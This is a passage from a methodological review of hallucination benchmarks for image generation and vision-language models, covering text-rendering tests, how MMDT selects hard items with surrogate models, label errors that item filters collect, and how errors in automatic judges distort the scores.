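The gap between English and Chinese has also closed for the best models. GPT Image 1.5 scored 97.3 on UltraText's easiest English prompts and 39.2 on the easiest Chinese ones, whereas GPT Image 2 scored over 99 on both. The Chinese prompts are not translations of the English ones, but that can hardly explain GPT Image 1.5's 58-point difference. It is less certain whether the progress extends to other scripts, such as those used for Arabic and Hindi, because all ten benchmarks that *UltraText Bench* compares use only English or Chinese.

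### Which of the four difficulties still matter

*T2LSC-Bench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a well-controlled test of the contradicting scene and the busy background. It takes 50 objects that normally carry text and pairs each with one suitable label and two unsuitable ones, such as "SNACK BOX" on a first-aid box. Each object appears in either a simple scene, with one to three other things, or a fuller one, with four to six. Six models each received 1,200 prompts.

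| Condition | Text correct and in the right place | Meaning of the text leaks into the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable label | 91.4% | 1.2% |
| Contradicting label | 90.9% | 18.1% |
| Simple scene | 91.1% | 11.4% |
| Fuller scene | 91.0% | 13.6% |

Neither difficulty affects the spelling much. Five of the six models got between 94.2% and 99.0% of the labels right overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 59.2%, mainly because of its Chinese text. MMDT prompts that add a contradicting scene to a single common word are therefore probably too easy for most of these models if they are scored only on whether the word appears. Prompts with a busy background probably are too, although MMDT's street scenes may be busier than the ones in this test.

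But the contradiction still causes hallucination elsewhere in the picture. Some models put food around the first-aid box because its label mentioned snacks, and others turned a storefront into a laundry to match its sign. Wang and colleagues call this semantic leakage. Kasaei and Rohban count unrequested additions like these as hallucination, and MMDT's check for a single word would miss them.

Telling the models to keep the meaning of the text out of the scene lowered leakage from 16.6% to 8.4%. Those figures include the suitable labels, which hardly ever leak, so leakage for contradicting labels alone must have dropped from about 24% to about 12%. GPT Image 1.5 improved a lot with the instruction, while Seedream 5.0 barely improved.

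As Wang and colleagues point out, a model isn't wrong to adapt the surroundings to the text if the user has left them open, so leakage is an error only when the prompt specifies the scene. A prompt for "Stop" beside a green light is a valid test because it specifies the light's color, and an image with a red light should fail.

There is less evidence about distortion and similar words. *WeGenBench* (2026) includes stylised lettering and visual effects in its 2,000 short text prompts, which suggests that its designers still consider them a challenge. The first step in improving MMDT's distortion test would be to replace blurring with effects that leave the word legible, and to check that the effect appears in the image. The similar-word prompts are worth keeping because they set up a direct conflict between two spellings, but they should ask for a less familiar word than "quite".

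### Renewing the scenario

Every string should be tested once in a plain control prompt, such as "Generate an image of the text 'stop'", and once with each added difficulty. Otherwise, a model that can't spell the string may appear to be easily distracted. A long added passage also needs a control of the same length, such as an explanation of an unrelated word.

**Longer strings.** Good models are hard to tell apart on short words. Suppose one model draws 99.9% of characters correctly and another 99.99%, and that errors are independent. They would get a four-letter word right 99.6% and 99.96% of the time, a difference too small to detect with 125 words. But the first model would get a 1,000-character page entirely right 37% of the time, and the second 90% (0.999 and 0.9999, each to the power of 1,000). Real errors tend to cluster, but longer text still separates the models better. A test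 set that runs from one word to a full page, as in *STRICT*, would also show where each model starts to fail.

**Invented words.** A model may draw "stop" correctly partly because it has seen so many stop signs. *TIQA* (2026) compared a real word ("world"), the same letters reordered ("wrodl") and a random string of equal length ("wuzxh") in an identical layout. It tested whether a word's meaning affects how people rate the look of its lettering, and found little effect. A hallucination test could measure accuracy on the same three strings to separate familiarity from copying, with the random string as the control, as in Lee and colleagues' test of reading.

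*Refining Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) already used unusual strings (misspelt words, typing errors and split words). Product codes and made-up brand names would be more practical, since people want those on packaging.

For a short string, the designer should require an exact match between the text in the picture and the requested text, ignoring line breaks and perhaps capitalization. Exact matching is too strict for a whole page, where one wrong comma would count as much as a missing paragraph, so the designer should also report the share of wrong characters. *X-Omni* stopped using edit distance for long texts because the OCR program didn't return separate blocks in a reliable order. Scoring each block separately would avoid this problem.

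LongLongTextBench measures only how much of the requested text appears in the image, so it doesn't penalise extra text. If the prompt asks for "stop" and the image contains "stop", "shop" and "here", the score is still 100%, even though precision is only one third. *UltraText Bench* describes two existing measures that do count extra text. TypeScore separates it from missing text and spelling errors, and PNED penalises every word left over after matching.

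Image models add unrequested text often enough that *StepX-OPD* (2026), a paper on training them, treats "unintended text rendering" as a separate problem. This includes words from the prompt that reappear in the picture. But a busy street naturally has shop signs and number plates, so a user who asks for that scene can't really object to them. A test for extra text is fair if the prompt says "no other text" or asks for a plain background.

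## Selecting the hard items

A candidate pool contains many items that almost any model gets right, so benchmark designers often run surrogate models on it and keep only the items those models do poorly on. MMDT does this in all six scenarios. Its surrogates are Stable Diffusion 2, OpenDalle and Kandinsky for text-to-image models, and Qwen-VL, InstructBLIP and a version of LLaVA built on the language model Mistral for image-to-text models. A filtered benchmark is harder and takes less compute to run, but its scores mean something different because the remaining items are not typical of the pool.

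### MMDT's two rules

For the natural selection scenario, which uses ordinary items with no added trap, Xu and colleagues looked for items that all three surrogates fail. For distraction and counterfactual reasoning, they ran each item with and without the change and kept those with the largest gap in performance. A prompt that the surrogates draw correctly until a comment mark is added is ideal for the distraction set. A prompt that they get wrong both times has no gap, so it could enter only the natural selection set.

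In the other three scenarios, the researchers kept the items on which the surrogates did worst, without comparing two versions of an item.

| Scenario | Items kept | Image prompts | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Failed by all surrogates | 500 of 8,000 | 500 of 10,000 |
| Distraction | Largest gap | 500 of 8,000 | 500 of 10,000 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | Largest gap | 500 of 8,000 | 500 of 8,000 |
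| Co-occurrence | Worst results | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Misleading | Worst results | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,250 |
| OCR | Worst results | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,200 |

Some filters are also much stricter than others. Natural selection kept one image question in twenty, and LLaVA's accuracy fell from 51.4% on the pool to zero on the selected set. Co-occurrence kept four in five, and LLaVA's accuracy fell only from 61.4% to 57.1%.

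### Results on natural selection

Because the natural selection items are ordinary, the filter is what makes this scenario hard. The surrogates averaged 43% to 51% on the two pools. These are the scores of the models that Xu and colleagues then tested on the selected sets:

| Task | Text-to-image | Image-to-text |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 32.1–56.0% | 10.0–27.0% |
| Counts | 10.6–40.5% | 36.3–57.3% |
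| Attributes | 19.7–49.6% | 4.0–15.0% |
| Spatial relations | 0.3–4.8% | 11.0–41.0% |
| Actions | Not tested | 7.0–22.0% |
| Average over tasks | 16.5–33.4% | 16.1–28.5% |

Xu and colleagues write that DALL·E 3 "consistently outperforms" the other image generators on these prompts, but it leads only on attributes. Flux does better on objects and counts, and Nova Canvas does best on spatial relations. DALL·E 3's average is 0.7 points higher than Flux's.

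They also conclude that image-to-text models are relatively good at counting. A difference in scoring may explain much of this. The tested models could earn a third of a mark for each type of object they counted correctly. The surrogates' counting scores all correspond to whole numbers of questions, which suggests that a surrogate had to get all three counts right to get any credit. If so, an answer with two correct counts failed during selection but later scored 67% for a tested model. Counting was the surrogates' worst task in the pool, at 5% to 12%.

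The attribute scores are odd in a different way. GPT-4o got 8% of these questions right and LLaVA got 6%, although the surrogates scored about 60% on the full pool. If the selected questions were only difficult, a stronger model would probably answer many more of them correctly than a weaker one. Wrong or overly narrow answer keys would give both models low scores.

### What each change costs before selection

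The full pools give a fairer estimate of a change's effect because nobody picked the items for their results. The drops in accuracy in this table are differences between the surrogates' published average accuracies, in percentage points.

| Surrogate | Base items | Distraction | Cost | Counterfactual | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 42.9% | 41.4% | 1.5 | 25.8% | 17.1 |
| OpenDalle | 49.2% | 47.8% | 1.4 | 25.8% | 23.4 |
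| Kandinsky | 48.9% | 48.1% | 0.8 | 32.7% | 16.2 |
| LLaVA | 51.4% (48.9%) | 50.2% | 1.2 | 37.6% | 11.3 |
| Qwen-VL | 51.4% (48.3%) | 49.9% | 1.5 | 33.3% | 15.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 43.6% (40.4%) | 41.8% | 1.8 | 34.9% | 5.5 |

The figures in brackets leave out action questions, which have no counterfactual version. Including them would overstate the drop in score on counterfactual questions by about 3 points for each of these models.

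Distraction therefore lowers every surrogate's score by less than 2 points, while counterfactual wording lowers the image generators' scores by 16 to 23 points and the image-to-text models' scores by about 5 to 15. The selected sets obscure this difference. Stable Diffusion 2 scored 42.9% on the base pool, 21.8% on the selected distraction prompts and 7.4% on the selected counterfactual ones. Comparing these scores would suggest that distraction lowers its score by 21 points and counterfactual wording by 36, which is less than twice as much. On the full pool, the drop from counterfactual wording is about eleven times as large as the drop from distraction.

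### Selected sets that were easier than the pool

The gap rule doesn't always select hard items. With red boxes on the photographs, LLaVA answered 10.2% of the counting questions in the pool correctly but 20.0% of those in the selected set. The other two surrogates also did better on the selected set, with Qwen-VL rising from 8.3% to 15.0% and InstructBLIP from 4.2% to 11.0%.

This happened because most counting questions in the pool were too hard for the surrogates even without boxes. The rule discards questions that all the surrogates fail both with and without boxes, because these have no gap. The remaining questions are mostly ones that at least some surrogates could answer without boxes. LLaVA can still get such a question right with boxes if the other two surrogates produce the gap.

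The rule selected for questions on which the boxes make a difference, although Xu and colleagues label these sets "challenging". Selecting this way is reasonable for a distraction test, as long as readers don't take the resulting score as a measure of general difficulty.

### Gaps that vanish on a retest

Models also make chance errors. An image generator starts from random noise, so it may draw two bats on one run and three on the next. If a designer runs each version of a prompt once and keeps the prompts with the largest gaps between versions, many of those gaps will be due to chance.

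Suppose that comment marks have no effect, and that each of three surrogates has a 50% chance of drawing any prompt correctly, with or without them. The designer runs both versions of 2,000 prompts once on each surrogate. By luck alone, all three surrogates will succeed on the plain version and fail on the marked one for about 31 prompts (2,000 ÷ 64). About 188 other prompts will have two fewer successes with the marks than without. The 125 prompts with the largest gaps will all come from these 219.

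| Prompts | Plain | With marks | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 50% | 50% | None |
| The 125 selected, first run | 87.5% | 12.5% | 75 points |
| The same 125, second run | 50% | 50% | None |

The filter has produced an effect of 75 points from marks that do nothing, and a second run removes it completely.

MMDT's own results may contain some of this. Kandinsky's accuracy on object prompts was 67.3% both with and without comment marks, so any losses were balanced by gains elsewhere in the pool. The gap rule selects prompts for losses, not gains, and Kandinsky scored only 52.3% on the selected object prompts. Comment marks may cause a real problem on some of those prompts, but it's impossible to tell how many from the published scores.

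The designer can solve this by using one run to select items and a fresh run of *both* versions to measure the effect. MMDT does this only in part. It tests models other than the surrogates, so the scores don't include the surrogates' chance failures, but it has no matching scores for the unchanged versions.

Scenario averages also can't be ranked against each other, because the selection rules differ. All ten image-to-text models scored 27 to 43 points higher on the selected questions with red boxes than on the selected ordinary questions, and Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is milder under distraction than in other scenarios. On the full pools, however, the surrogates did slightly worse with boxes than without them.

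### Why designers filter anyway

With filtering, people check 500 items instead of 10,000, and researchers pay for 500 images from each commercial model instead of 8,000. Filtering also keeps a benchmark useful for longer, because a test can't show which models are better if most of them get almost everything right.

Filtering out easy examples can make a dataset much harder. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested a filtering method called AFLite on four text datasets with 18 language models. AFLite trains many weak classifiers on a model's internal representation of the examples, then repeatedly removes examples that most of the classifiers get right. On one of the datasets, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the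 strongest model, none scored above 45%.

Benchmark designers still select hard items by keeping those that models fail. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of exam questions with images, started with 68,214 questions, ran four models on them one after another, and kept the 3,466 that all four failed. It used the models only to judge difficulty, and relied on the original exams' answer keys and human checks to confirm that the questions were valid.

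### What filtering does to rankings

Phang and colleagues also found three problems with filtering. The ranking of models changed with the choice of filtering model, especially when that model was strong. Models did disproportionately badly on sets they had filtered themselves, and nearly all fell several places in the ranking. Filtering also favoured examples on which human annotators disagreed.

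Some instability in the rankings is expected from a harder test, because a few answers can change the order when every model scores between 35% and 45%. A model's fall in rank on a set filtered using that model is a more serious problem, because the set then measures how much a model resembles the filter as well as how good it is.

MMDT reduces this problem by using three surrogates, but the problem may still have affected LLaVA's results. LLaVA came last of ten models in the natural selection scenario, where the filter had removed every item that another version of LLaVA could answer. It came sixth on the items with red boxes, where the selection may have favoured it. LLaVA is also one of the weaker models in the test, so the filter may not fully explain its last place.

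Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not measuring a set's difficulty with the models used to filter it. They suggest that using several filters together might make rankings fairer but wouldn't stop the filtering from favouring disputed examples.

### Filters collect wrong labels

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong, so a filter that selects the questions models fail will keep both kinds. Guo (2026) measured this effect in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, using 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, an image classification dataset that two groups of researchers have independently relabelled. About 11% of all the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% of the labels on the 1,892 photographs that all 66 classifiers in the main analysis got wrong.

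A simple formula connects these figures:

share of wrong labels after filtering = share before × share of mislabelled items that survive ÷ share of all items that survive

Of all the photographs, 11.1% were mislabelled. The filter kept 3.8% of all photographs but about 21% of the mislabelled ones, so about 61% of the photographs it kept were mislabelled (11.1% × 21 ÷ 3.8). Only 11% of those it kept were what a designer would want, with a correct label and a single labelled object that none of the 66 classifiers could name.

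Retesting filters out chance errors but not wrong labels, which cause the same failure every time. When the 66 classifiers saw eight new random crops of each surviving photograph, they gave the original label only 0.7% of the time. A designer who keeps only repeatable failures may therefore end up with a higher share of wrong labels.

Guo found a similar pattern in VQA v2, a large set of questions about images with ten human answers each. The official answer was "disputed" (given by fewer than half of the annotators) for 19% of all questions. Among questions that one vision-language model failed, the median disputed share was 44%. It rose to 59% when three models failed and 66% when all six did. A disputed answer may still be correct, but a model's failure to match it is weak evidence of hallucination.

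MMDT's natural selection rule also requires three models to fail. On the pool of 2,000 object questions, these surrogate models failed 22.1%, 20.8% and 24.1% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on about 22 questions. All three failed on at least 100, so something about those questions must have contributed to the shared failures. Either difficult photographs or wrong answer keys would explain this.

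### Whether human review is enough

Human reviewers can remove many of these errors. Guo checked ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that defeated an image classifier and that people then screened for clarity. About 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet. In AdVQA, whose questions had to fool a model and then pass human checks, the share of disputed answers was 10.5%, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2.

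A review can miss many labeling errors. ImageNet-Hard removed 2,280 photographs with debatable labels, yet for 32% of the remaining ImageNet photographs that Guo could check, none of the answers the benchmark accepts was correct.

Xu and colleagues used the surrogates to select items, then had people verify every selected item and its label. This order is right because it directs human effort to the items most likely to be faulty. However, their description of the review doesn't include how many items people rejected or how often two reviewers agreed, so it is hard to know which of Guo's examples MMDT resembles.

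A reviewer would need to catch questions like the one about the man and his sliding snowboard, which expects the answer "happy" even though the photograph can't settle how he would feel. If all three surrogates sensibly answer "surprised", the filter will score the question as an excellent test of hallucination. It appears in the paper as an example of how questions were written, so it may not be in the selected set, but a set with many questions like it would produce the pattern in the attribute scores, where strong and weak models fail almost equally.

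Reviewers who don't know the expected answer would be more likely to notice faulty questions. They should also review some random items from the pool. If they reject many more of the selected items than of the random ones, the filter has been selecting faulty questions.

### Errors inherited from COCO

MMDT also takes many of its answers from COCO, whose labels contain known errors. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked the labels for the 500 COCO photographs used in POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in an image.

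| POPE's answer | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No, random absent object | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No, frequent absent object | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No, absent object that often appears with those present | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Typical errors include a mouse and keyboard labelled as a laptop, and people behind glass whom the annotators missed. It is also unclear whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. The last row matters most for stress tests. Objects that usually accompany what is pictured make good traps, but they are also more likely to be there unnoticed. Choosing them instead of random objects raised the share of doubtful labels from 1.6% to 9.5%, before any surrogate filtered the questions.

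Correcting the labels changed the ranking. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 models on F1, while PaliGemma2-3B rose from fourteenth to fourth. InternVL2.5-26B missed 98 objects under the old labels but only 12 under the new ones, so at least 86 of the original misses involved a wrong or ambiguous label. A designer who had used this model as a surrogate and kept only the items it missed would have built a test mostly from items with wrong or ambiguous labels.

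False alarms have a similar problem. *DASH* (2025) rechecked the 137 POPE questions on which the model PaliGemma reported an object that was absent according to COCO's labels. It found 31 ambiguous and took the amount of label noise among such errors as a sign that POPE is saturated. Correcting the labels doesn't make POPE hard again, since Neuhaus and Hein report that many models still get more than 90% of both kinds of question right.

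Counting questions can also have wrong answer keys. COCO's annotators were supposed to outline a few members of a large group and mark the rest as a "crowd", but *TIDE* (2020), a study of errors in object detection, reports that missing or incorrect crowd marks are very common. If a photograph of a full grandstand lacks the mark, the labels may cover only a handful of people, and a model that counts more will be scored as wrong.

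These errors affect image questions much more than image prompts. A prompt for three people and two bats is still clear if the original photograph contained four people, because the prompt determines the correct picture.

### Writing hard items directly

Designers can avoid some of these problems by writing difficult items without running a filter. For *InfiHall-Bench*, Qiao, Zhong and colleagues (2027) asked a language model for prompts likely to expose failures in three named image generators from the Infinity family. The instructions ruled out rare objects, ambiguity and specialist knowledge. One prompt describes a woman in a kitchen cracking an egg into a blue bowl, beside a toaster with its lever pushed down. Automatic checks and a manual review left 411 prompts. The researchers don't report using a model's success as a reason to remove a prompt.

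With this approach, a prompt can't be selected as hard just because a model had bad luck on it, since nobody chooses the prompts by their results. The approach also doesn't seem to have put the named models at a special disadvantage. The largest of them, Infinity-8B, scored 65.8 out of 100, close to FLUX.1-dev's 67.1 and ahead of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's 64.0. The language model may not have known enough about Infinity's weaknesses to target them. If so, naming the models achieved little more than asking for hard prompts in general would have.

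The prompts still leave models room to improve, and they separate the three Infinity models by 15 points, compared with 6 on an older benchmark. But the difficulty is uneven: Infinity-8B scored 96.1 for drawing the right overall scene and 56.6 for spatial relations, so the scene part of the test is already close to saturated. The language model was told to combine two to four skills in each prompt, but the finished prompts average slightly more than four, so its output needs checking against such instructions.

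People can write the items instead. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* compares three sources of answers for testing programs that detect hallucinations: random model outputs, outputs that a second model flagged as likely hallucinations, and answers that people wrote with deliberate mistakes. Annotators agreed most about the human-written answers and least about the random ones. The writers could also cover each type of error evenly, whereas the second model rarely flagged miscounts or misread text.

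This is only indirect evidence for stress tests, because people wrote faulty answers, not questions that lead a model to give them. The instructions to include a single type of mistake may also have made the errors unusually easy to label. Cost is another limit, and only 400 of the 1,600 human-written samples were written from scratch. The other 1,200 are machine translations that people checked and corrected.

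### Reporting the pool and the selected set together

A designer who filters items can publish results for both the full pool and the selected items. Running every model on all 8,000 prompts may be too expensive, but a random sample would be enough. The designer would then report each model's accuracy on the base and changed versions of the random items, and on both versions of the selected items in a fresh run.

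The random sample shows how much a change lowers the score on a typical item, which is probably very little for comment marks. The selected set shows whether adding a mark makes some prompts fail reliably. If the same 50 prompts out of 2,000 fail on every run with the mark and succeed on every run without it, the weakness is real and worth fixing, even though it lowers the pool average by only 2.5 points.

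## Scoring answers and images

Testing one model on all six of MMDT's hallucination scenarios produces 2,900 images or answers. People can't check that many for every model, so most benchmarks use a judge, which is a program or another model that decides whether each output is correct. Xu and colleagues use five kinds:

| Judge | What it decides in MMDT | What it can't decide |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector (GroundingDINO) | Which objects a generated image contains, how many and where | Colour, material or mood |
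| Vision-language model (LLaVA) | Whether an object in a generated image has the requested attribute | Anything that LLaVA itself misperceives |
| OCR program (EasyOCR) | Whether a generated image contains the requested word | Whether the rest of the image fits the prompt |
| Language model (Llama 3) | Whether a free answer matches the reference answer | Whether the reference answer is right |
| Search for negative words | Whether an answer rejects a false claim | What the negative word refers to |

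### Where each judge goes wrong

GroundingDINO takes the name of an object and draws a box around everything in the image that seems to match. MMDT counts the boxes and compares their coordinates. The boxes are flat, so a ball lying far away on a lawn can count as "above" a cup near the camera. The detector can also miss objects. If it finds each object in a correct picture 90% of the time, it finds all three objects of a spatial prompt only 73% of the time (0.9³). These misses can't explain spatial scores near 1%, but they would keep even a perfect image model well below 100%.

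LLaVA answers questions such as "Is the fire hydrant rusty?" The answer is always "yes" for a correct picture, so a judge that always answered "yes" would give every model a perfect score. This version of LLaVA passed none of the surrogates' pictures for the selected counterfactual attribute prompts, so it does answer "no" fairly often. Also asking the opposite question ("Is the fire hydrant clean and new?") would show how much its answers depend on the wording.

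If the picture has no hydrant, the question "Is the hydrant rusty?" contains a false premise, which is one of the traps used in MMDT to test models. A scoring method called DSG (Davidsonian scene graph) avoids this problem by making some questions depend on others. As *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (2024) explains, a "yes" counts only if the judge also answered "yes" to the questions it depends on, so "Is the hydrant rusty?" scores nothing unless the judge answered "yes" to "Is there a hydrant?"

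For questions about objects, attributes and actions, Llama 3 grades the model's reply using the question and the accepted answers, but not the photograph. It can treat "barrow" as equivalent to "wheelbarrow", which simple word matching would miss. But it will probably also accept "a wheelbarrow full of sand" when there is no sand, because the reply contains the expected object. For spatial questions, MMDT searches the reply for the correct direction. If the correct direction is "right", the wrong answer "right above the bowl" could pass.

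### A model that always says no

Searching for negative words can mark wrong answers as correct and correct answers as wrong. Suppose a photograph shows a parked motorcycle with no rider, and the question is what is written on the rider's helmet.

| Answer | MMDT's verdict | Does it reject the false premise? |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no rider." | Correct | Yes |
| "The motorcycle is parked and unoccupied." | Hallucination | Yes |
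| "It says Honda, but the smaller text is not legible." | Correct | No |

The more serious problem is that a model could pass the whole misleading scenario by always objecting, because every question contains a falsehood. What Nova Lite's 80.4% means therefore depends on how the model responds to questions with true premises:

| Model | Rejects false premises | Accepts true premises | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
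| Always objects | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Never objects | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Nova Lite, if it never objects to a true premise | 80.4% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Nova Lite, if it objects to true premises just as often | 80.4% | 19.6% | 50% |

In the last case, the model couldn't tell true premises from false ones. Its low score on false claims about documents makes a blanket habit unlikely, but doesn't rule out a milder one.

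True-premise controls, such as the same question about a photograph that does have a rider, would show whether a model also objects to true premises. Fifty controls would easily distinguish a model that objects to 5% of them from one that objects to 80%. The word search can't score these controls, however, because a correct answer might contain "no" without objecting to the premise, for example by quoting a helmet that reads "No Fear".

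### A blank picture with two thirds of the marks

MMDT's counterfactual baseball prompt calls for three bats, no people and no ball, and the score is the share of these three counts that are right. If a correct zero earns the same credit as any other correct number, the scores are:

| Picture | People (target 0) | Bats (target 3) | Balls (target 0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bats | Correct | Correct | Correct | 100% |
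| Three bats and a person | Wrong | Correct | Correct | 67% |
| Blank | Correct | Wrong | Correct | 67% |
| The original scene | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0% |

A blank picture therefore scores as well as one that is nearly right. The prompt that replaces a giraffe and a zebra with a panda has the same flaw, because a blank picture correctly omits two of the three animals. If every counterfactual object prompt had two objects to leave out and one to include, a blank picture would score about 67%, higher than the best model's 58.9%.

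Under this rule, refusing a prompt could raise a model's score if the software saves a blank image in response, even though no image model is designed to produce blank images.

Ignoring the zeros would create the opposite problem, since a picture of three bats in a crowd of people would then score 100%. A better rule is to pass a picture only if all the counts are right, and to report separately how often models draw what should be there and how often they leave out what shouldn't. The designer should also publish the score of a blank picture, which requires no image model.

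### How judge errors change a score

Even a judge that applies a sensible rule makes mistakes, and their effect on the score depends on how good the tested model is. The formula, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives in a slightly different form, is:

measured accuracy = true accuracy × share of correct outputs passed + (1 − true accuracy) × share of wrong outputs passed

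Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct outputs and, by mistake, 20% of wrong ones.

| True accuracy | Correct outputs passed | Wrong outputs passed | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| 30% | 27% | 14% | 41% |
| 50% | 45% | 10% | 55% |
| 90% | 81% | 2% | 83% |

The judge's errors raise weak models' scores and lower strong models' scores, so a true gap of 20 points between two models appears as 14. Incorrectly passing an output matters most on hard items. When true accuracy is 10%, two thirds of the outputs the judge passes are wrong. This is a particular concern for benchmarks that select items because models fail them.

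If the judge's error rates are known, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to reverse the calculation:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − share of wrong outputs passed) ÷ (share of correct outputs passed − share of wrong outputs passed)

For a measured accuracy of 41%, this gives (0.41 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.30, which matches the true accuracy. The correction becomes unstable when the judge passes correct and wrong outputs at similar rates, because the formula then divides by a small number.

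Using the same correction for every model is also risky. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time, and the judge passes 95% of its correct outputs and 5% of its wrong ones. Model B is right 50% of the time, but its mistakes look more convincing, so the judge passes 95% of its correct outputs and 30% of its wrong ones. The measured scores are 59% for A and 62.5% for B, which ranks the worse model first.

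A real judge's accuracy can differ this much between the models it scores. In one of Fiedler's tests, Mistral Large judged two language models' answers to biology questions. Its pass rate was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones by 38 percentage points for Qwen 2.5, but by only 9 for Gemma 3. In the same study, applying one model's correction to both could lead to a confident conclusion in favour of the wrong model. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) instead corrects each condition separately and requires the human-labelled examples to resemble the outputs being scored. In a stress test, the judge's error rates on ordinary prompts may therefore not apply once the designer adds a trap.

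### What 100 manual checks can show

Xu and colleagues checked two of their automatic scoring methods by hand. EasyOCR matched human judgment on 98 of 100 generated images, and the search for negative words matched it on 93 of 100 answers. If these were random samples, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 93% to 99% for EasyOCR and 86% to 97% for the word search. They give no agreement figure in their descriptions of GroundingDINO, LLaVA and Llama 3.

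The overall agreement doesn't show which way the errors go. If 20 of the 100 answers really rejected the false claim, the seven disagreements could raise the measured score to 27% if all were wrong passes, or lower it to 13% if all were wrong failures. Agreement can also be high for a useless judge. DALL·E 2 scored 11.2% on drawing text, so a program that marked all its pictures as failures without reading them would agree with EasyOCR about 89% of the time.

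A sample of 100 answers is also too small to check the word search's accuracy on each model. The misleading scenario has ten models and five tasks, so the sample averages two answers per combination. If Nova Lite phrases its refusals differently from GPT-4o, the word search could be much less accurate for one of them without noticeably changing the overall 93%.

A more useful check would have people grade, for each model and scenario, about 50 outputs that the judge passed and 50 that it failed. Suppose the judge passes 41% of a model's outputs, and people find that 66% of the passes and 5% of the failures are correct. The true accuracy is then about 30% (0.41 × 0.66 + 0.59 × 0.05). This estimate doesn't assume that the judge treats all models alike.

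### How automatic image scores drift from human ones

A judge that worked well on older generated images may not work well on newer ones. The best evidence comes from GenEval, a benchmark of 553 simple prompts that scores images with an object detector trained on COCO, much as MMDT uses GroundingDINO. *GenEval* (2023) reports that the detector's verdicts agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with eight image models and more than 23,000 human annotations.

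The last column of this table, which isn't from their paper, shows what a judge with fixed error rates would report if it passed 87% of correct pictures and 14% of wrong ones. These rates were chosen to fit the other columns.

| Image model | Human score | GenEval's score | Score from a judge with fixed error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5% | 44.8% | 45% |
| SDXL | 56.6% | 53.5% | 55% |
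| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2% | 69.8% | 69% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0% | 69.6% | 70% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1% | 62.9% | 67% |
| BAGEL, with reasoning | 87.7% | 78.8% | 78% |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4% | 81.4% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1% | 75.4% | 82% |

GenEval scores were within about 3 points of human scores for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. As a result, Gemini ranked third on GenEval but narrowly first in the human scores. Many papers report GenEval improvements of only 2 or 3 points, far less than the error for Gemini.

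Kamath and colleagues call this "benchmark drift" and attribute it to changes in how generated images look. In their example, GenEval's detector recognises a dining table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but mistakes one generated by BAGEL for a bench. COCO photographs usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them.

However, much of the growing gap could have arisen without the judge getting worse. As in the error table above, a judge with constant error rates underrates strong models and overrates weak ones, so the gap grows as the models improve. This judge comes within 2 points of GenEval's score for six of the eight models. It also comes within about 4 points for all six models that Kamath and colleagues retested with longer, rewritten prompts, even though those results weren't used to choose the rates. The two exceptions on the original prompts, FLUX.1-dev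 and Gemini, are the best candidates for real drift. Publishing the judge's error rates for each model would show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

GenEval is nearly useless for comparing the best models. Human raters gave Gemini a score of 96.7% with rewritten prompts, so most of the remaining failures may be scoring errors. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for improving generated images, had GPT-5.5 review 227 pictures that GenEval had failed, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. The review left out pictures that GenEval had passed, so it could only raise the generator's score. MMDT's detector could develop the same problem if researchers run the benchmark on current image models without rechecking the detector.

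### Judges that answer questions about a picture

Many newer benchmarks replace the detector with a vision-language model. In *TIFA* (2023), a language model turns the prompt into multiple-choice questions, a second model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of correct answers. VQAScore asks only whether the image shows the whole prompt, and the score is the probability that the model gives to "yes". Lei and colleagues use weighted questions of this kind in CF-World. Questions can also test facts that the prompt doesn't state. *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering* asks whether a picture is factually accurate.

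Kamath and colleagues combine the two methods in Soft-TIFA. It uses one question about each object, count, attribute and relation in the prompt, and averages the probabilities of the correct answers. The version for whole prompts uses the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the *n* probabilities), so one low probability lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average.

To compare these methods, Kamath and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen correct picture scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. This happened 94.5% of the time with Soft-TIFA, 92.4% with VQAScore and 91.6% with TIFA. Soft-TIFA also remained more reliable on image models newer than the judge. VQAScore became less reliable on those models, so replacing a detector with a vision-language model doesn't by itself prevent drift.

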